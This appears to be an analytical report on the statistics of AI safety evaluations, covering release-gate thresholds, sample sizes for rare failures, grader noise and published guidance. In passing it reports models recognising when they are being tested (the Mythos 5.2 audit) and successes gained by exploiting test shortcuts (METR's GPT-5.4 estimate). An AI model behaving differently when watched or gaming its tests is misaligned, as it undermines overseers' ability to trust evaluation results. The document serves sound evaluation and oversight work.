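AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures can rule out a 1% failure rate, but a model with a 0.1% rate would pass all 520 prompts more often than not. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 prompts to keep the chance of a run with no failures below 5% when the true rate is 0.01%, and even that may not be enough if the prompts don't resemble real use.

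*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) finds a similar barrier to detecting the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. No method can detect a gap as large as the model's error rate until the number of labeled answers times the error rate is about one. The paper also proves that no number of verdicts from another model can replace those labels.

One way around the barrier is to test where failures are most likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples more of them, and reweights the results to estimate the overall rate. Suppose 1% of requests are risky and have a 0.9% defect rate, while the other 99% have a rate of about 0.001%. The overall rate is then about 0.01%. A thousand prompts drawn from all requests would produce 0.1 defects on average, while a thousand risky ones would produce nine, enough to measure the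 risky group well. But a clean sample of 1,000 from the remaining requests shows only that their rate is below about 0.3%, thirty times the overall rate. The method is much better at finding and estimating known kinds of failure than at proving that no others exist.

Skilled red-teaming can also provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If dangerous models had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to lower the odds as much. But the calculation depends on knowing both of the campaign's success rates, and measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to be dangerous. The campaign also counts as one trial, however many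 messages it contains.

### Strict bounds or more releases?

The best argument for the strict rule is that it gives the developer of a good model a reason to test it properly, and the developer is the party best able to collect more data. Under the simple rule, a bad model is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With a 2% limit, a model with a 3% defect rate passes 20% of the time on 300 prompts but 56% of the time on 50. Under the strict rule, no model can pass on 50 prompts, because even zero defects would be compatible with a true rate above 2%.

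The argument against the strict rule is that blocking a release can itself be unsafe. Suppose the version in service has a 3% defect rate and its replacement has 1%. With 300 prompts and a 2% limit, the strict rule blocks the replacement 80% of the time, and users keep the worse model. This objection is strong for routine updates to a model already in use, but weaker for a new model with new dangerous abilities, because blocking its release prevents any exposure to them. The objection also becomes much weaker as tests grow. With 3,000 prompts, the strict rule passes a model with a 1% defect rate more than 99% of the time.

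The relative harm of the two errors determines how large the margin should be. Let the loss ratio be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. The expected cost is lowest if the team releases the model only when:

Probability that the model is unsafe ≤ 1 / (1 + loss ratio)

If the evidence from before the test is weak and the uncertainty is roughly normal, JCGM's figures convert this probability into a distance below the limit.

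| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 standard errors |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 standard errors |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 standard errors |

The simple rule treats the two errors as equally bad, while a 95% bound treats a false pass as about 19 times as bad as a false fail. With 300 prompts and a 2% limit, the standard error at the limit is 0.81 points. If a false pass were 999 times as bad as a false fail, the measured rate would have to be 2.5 points below the limit. No model could pass, because the limit itself is only 2%, and the team would have to run a larger test or rely on other evidence.

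The right rule also depends on prior evidence. Kaur starts from even odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and assumes that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. A test with no harmful answers then justifies release only if it covers at least 915 prompts. But a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 prompts without a harmful answer only 1% of the time. A workable gate for such a model has to allow some harmful answers and use several thousand prompts.

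## What do developers and evaluators do in practice?

At the large AI developers, people decide whether to release a model, and scores from model graders inform that decision. Most published release gates with fixed numerical limits come from teams that build applications on language models. Official guidance recommends confidence intervals and repeated trials, but the most detailed documents were written for tests of a model's abilities, not its safety.

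### Scores in system cards and risk reports

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. One of its examples, similar to the prompts in the medicine suite, is a user who asks about the right dose of a drug and means no harm.

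When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The difference between the two models' scores includes the noise in both. If two models each answer a separate set of 500 prompts and have defect rates near 4%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so an improvement from 4.5% to 3.5% could easily be due to chance.

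Developers publish many of these scores in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) describes a wide range of safety tests it ran before deployment, in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of the policy took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, so a reader comparing two cards has to check which version applied to each.

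The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a figure that depends directly on a model grader. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured whether the model recognized that it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

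The rise from 36% to 43% could be chance if each model had 100 independent transcripts, because the difference would be about one standard error. With 1,000 per model, it would be more than three standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Random variation in the judge would matter less. If the judge were equally likely to give a 5 or a 6 to each of 100 transcripts out of 1,000, scoring all 1,000 again would typically move the share by only half a percentage point. Changing the judge between models could move it much more.

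The post itself focuses more on disclosure. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common awareness is, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the card's other safety results.

OpenAI also uses model graders and publishes some uncertainty intervals in its system cards. Messing points out that these intervals don't account for the choice of problems.

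Government evaluators have also used model graders before a release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes at the time, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their report includes appendices on how the US institute developed the judge for its safeguard tests and on the prompt the grader received. Publishing the prompt is useful because rewriting a grader's instructions can change a safety score substantially, as Zhang found.

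Some release documents combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from eight numbered claims. Anthropic states likelihoods in words. For example, it considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". Its four arguments for this draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the new models' training, and an alignment assessment. Scores from graded audits can support the alignment assessment, but they are only part of the case.

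### What developers ask outside evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes what evaluation standards should require outside testers to disclose. The list has six parts:

- the claim that the evaluation tests
- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts and retries
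- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- the checks for problems that could invalidate the result

The list does not include confidence intervals, repeated gradings of the same answer, or the grader's agreement with people. The retries in the budget are the tested model's attempts at a task. OpenAI does ask evaluators to report their scoring method when they compare systems, and it warns about unfair scoring and incorrect reference answers.

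The playbook concentrates on errors that more data would not remove, which can be very large. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours. A confidence interval around the first figure would not have revealed this. But when a safeguard fails in 4.5% of tests, against a limit of 5%, readers also need to know how much that rate would change in another run.

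One of OpenAI's examples supports re-grading an old model's answers after the grader changes. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

Anthropic is more specific about graders in criteria linked to its wellbeing research grants. It asks researchers to calibrate graders against labels from human experts, report the agreement, consider scoring with a different model from those under test, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also wants experts involved in borderline cases, where verdicts are most likely to change between runs. Agreement alone isn't an adequate measure when defects are rare, though. If 0.5% of answers are defective, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 99.5% of the time but catches no defects. Researchers would need to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

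### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the draft identifies random sampling of the model's answers and the choice of test items as the two sources of variation, which add together. The draft does not list the grader as a separate source, so the grader's randomness counts as variation between answers unless evaluators grade some answers twice.

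The draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same tasks or may fail different ones each time. Developers can target consistent failures much more easily than unpredictable ones. The evidence concerns the agents being tested, but the same distinction applies to a grader that misgrades 5% of answers.

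The regression method for estimating uncertainty in NIST AI 800-3 has not filled this gap. NIST applied it to 22 models on three ability tests with known correct answers, so the results don't show how much variation a model grader would add to a safety score.

The most detailed advice on graders comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In its July 2026 guide, the network advises evaluators to run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals. It also advises them to check a grader's verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample, and to consider using several graders and prediction-powered inference. It asks evaluators to pay particular attention to graders whose output varies between runs, and to weigh those graders against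 rule-based checks.

Evaluators should also keep the grader's logs, along with the model version, provider and all settings. An outsider can recalculate the score and its binomial interval from logs with one verdict per answer, and can also estimate the flip rate if the logs contain two verdicts per answer.

The Network also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on 70% to 80% of the items and calculate the final result from the other 20% to 30%. This prevents them from tuning the test to the items that produce the reported score, but it makes the score less precise. With a suite of 500 prompts, only 100 to 150 remain for the final result. At a 4% defect rate, the standard error rises from 0.88 percentage points to between 1.6 and 2.0. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

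The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, refusals or a model's propensity to behave in certain ways. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so it offers no rule for turning a score into a decision. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test claims about propensity. Yet Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm. Teams can apply much of the advice to safety tests, but they have to adapt it to low defect rates, where the normal approximation fails and a few false alarms can double the score.

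According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (in an appendix to its safety and security chapter). Grader bias is a matter of internal validity, while grader variance is most closely related to reproducibility. In the 300-item example, two gradings of the same answers lead to different release decisions 45% of the time, so a developer would struggle to call that result reproducible.

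### Where fixed numbers decide

Numerical limits apply at different stages of an evaluation, and most of them do not decide a release.

| System | What the number applies to | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content-safety evaluators | One answer | Severity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, by default | The answer passes or fails |
| Audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 | One transcript | Score of 6 out of 10 | The transcript counts toward the reported share |
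| AILuminate benchmark | A whole model, and each hazard category | Boundaries between five grades | A grade from Poor to Excellent |
| Marketing assistant's release gate | One build of the application | 95% safety pass rate, and four other limits | Promote, hold or roll back |

Microsoft's default limit applies to single answers, so a team that wants a release gate must also set a limit on the defect rate. AILuminate grades a whole model, but a customer or developer still decides which grade is good enough.

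In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the marketing assistant's gate promotes a build that meets all five limits and rolls back a build if any measure falls below 70% of its target, which is 66.5% for the safety pass rate. It holds all other builds for engineers to review. The developer chose the limits from results in earlier pilot runs and describes the 5% allowance for safety failures as room for borderline queries.

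This hold zone lies entirely below the limit. Suppose a build faces 40 safety tests and meets the other four limits. It is promoted with up to two failures, held with three to 13, and rolled back with 14 or more. A single changed verdict can turn a promotion into a hold, which engineers then have to review, but it will almost never cause a rollback. A wrongly promoted build gets no review. A build with a true safety pass rate of 92% would be promoted 37% of the time. A hold rule based on confidence bounds would hold these builds, but it could never promote a build on only 40 tests, because even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

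The gate compares the observed rates with the limits but does not account for uncertainty in those rates. The developer calculated intervals only afterwards, for the study. The narrow interval for the safety pass rate, 96.8% to 97.4%, describes the average over 38 runs of different builds. A single build that passed 97 of 100 safety tests would have a 95% interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, which includes the limit.

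The safety limit never affected a decision during the study, but the same framework could be much more sensitive to grader noise in other settings. For clinical applications, the developer suggests a safety pass rate of at least 99%. With 40 tests, that allows no failures, so a single answer that the grader fails in half of its runs would hold an otherwise perfect build half the time.

The gate's scores came from automated checks of the system's logs. To compare these scores with judgments of the answers themselves, the developer had two people and a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge assess 60 cases without seeing the gate's results. The judge agreed with the gate on 63% of the cases, with one person on 80%, and with the other on 73%. The two people agreed with each other on 83%.

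Much of the disagreement arose because the gate and the judge checked for different faults. The gate rejected 20 cases, 16 of them for being too slow, and the judge accepted 13 of those 20. The judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate had accepted, for reasons such as incomplete answers and invented product features. Replacing log checks with a model grader would therefore change many individual results even if the grader were perfectly consistent.

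### Does noise matter when people decide?

A developer could object that grader noise is mainly a problem for automatic gates. People who review a release don't have to treat 4.9% and 5.1% as opposite results. They can read transcripts, ask for another test and consider evidence that doesn't depend on the grader, as in Anthropic's risk report. On this view, a half-point difference between runs is unlikely to change the release decision.

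Reviewers often see one score and treat it as more precise than it is. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) says that people often treat coding scores as precise measurements and increasingly use them to help decide which models to deploy. It found that the computing setup alone could change scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. This evidence concerns coding tests, but reviewers can easily make the same mistake with a safety score reported without an uncertainty interval.

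A reviewer who reasons correctly from a grader's defect count can still reach very different conclusions about the same answers from one grading to the next. In the 300-item example, about one grading in eleven finds five defects, and nine defects are equally likely. Suppose the reviewer takes the count at face value and wants to know whether the model's defect rate is 2% or 4%. Five defects favor the 2% rate by about 14 to 1, while nine favor the 4% rate by about 1.3 to 1. The long-run average of seven favors the 2% rate by about 3 to 1.

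Suppose other evidence already favors the 2% rate by 100 to 1 and is independent of the score. The combined odds are then about 1,400 to 1 after the grading that found five defects and 79 to 1 after the one that found nine. Both would probably lead to the same decision. The objection is therefore right when the other evidence is strong and independent, but not when the graded score is the main evidence about a particular harm.

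It is difficult to establish that test results are independent, because a grader's bias affects every test it marks. Experience with earlier models is a different kind of evidence, but it may also depend on scores from similar graders.

Human judgment also makes it easier for a team that wants to release a model to dismiss a bad result as noise and accept a good one without rechecking it. This has the same effect as retrying until the model passes. Messing warns that developers can exploit unmeasured variation by optimizing for it instead of making real improvements. Reviewers can guard against this by deciding before the test how many gradings they will run and which results would make them delay the release, and by asking to see every run.
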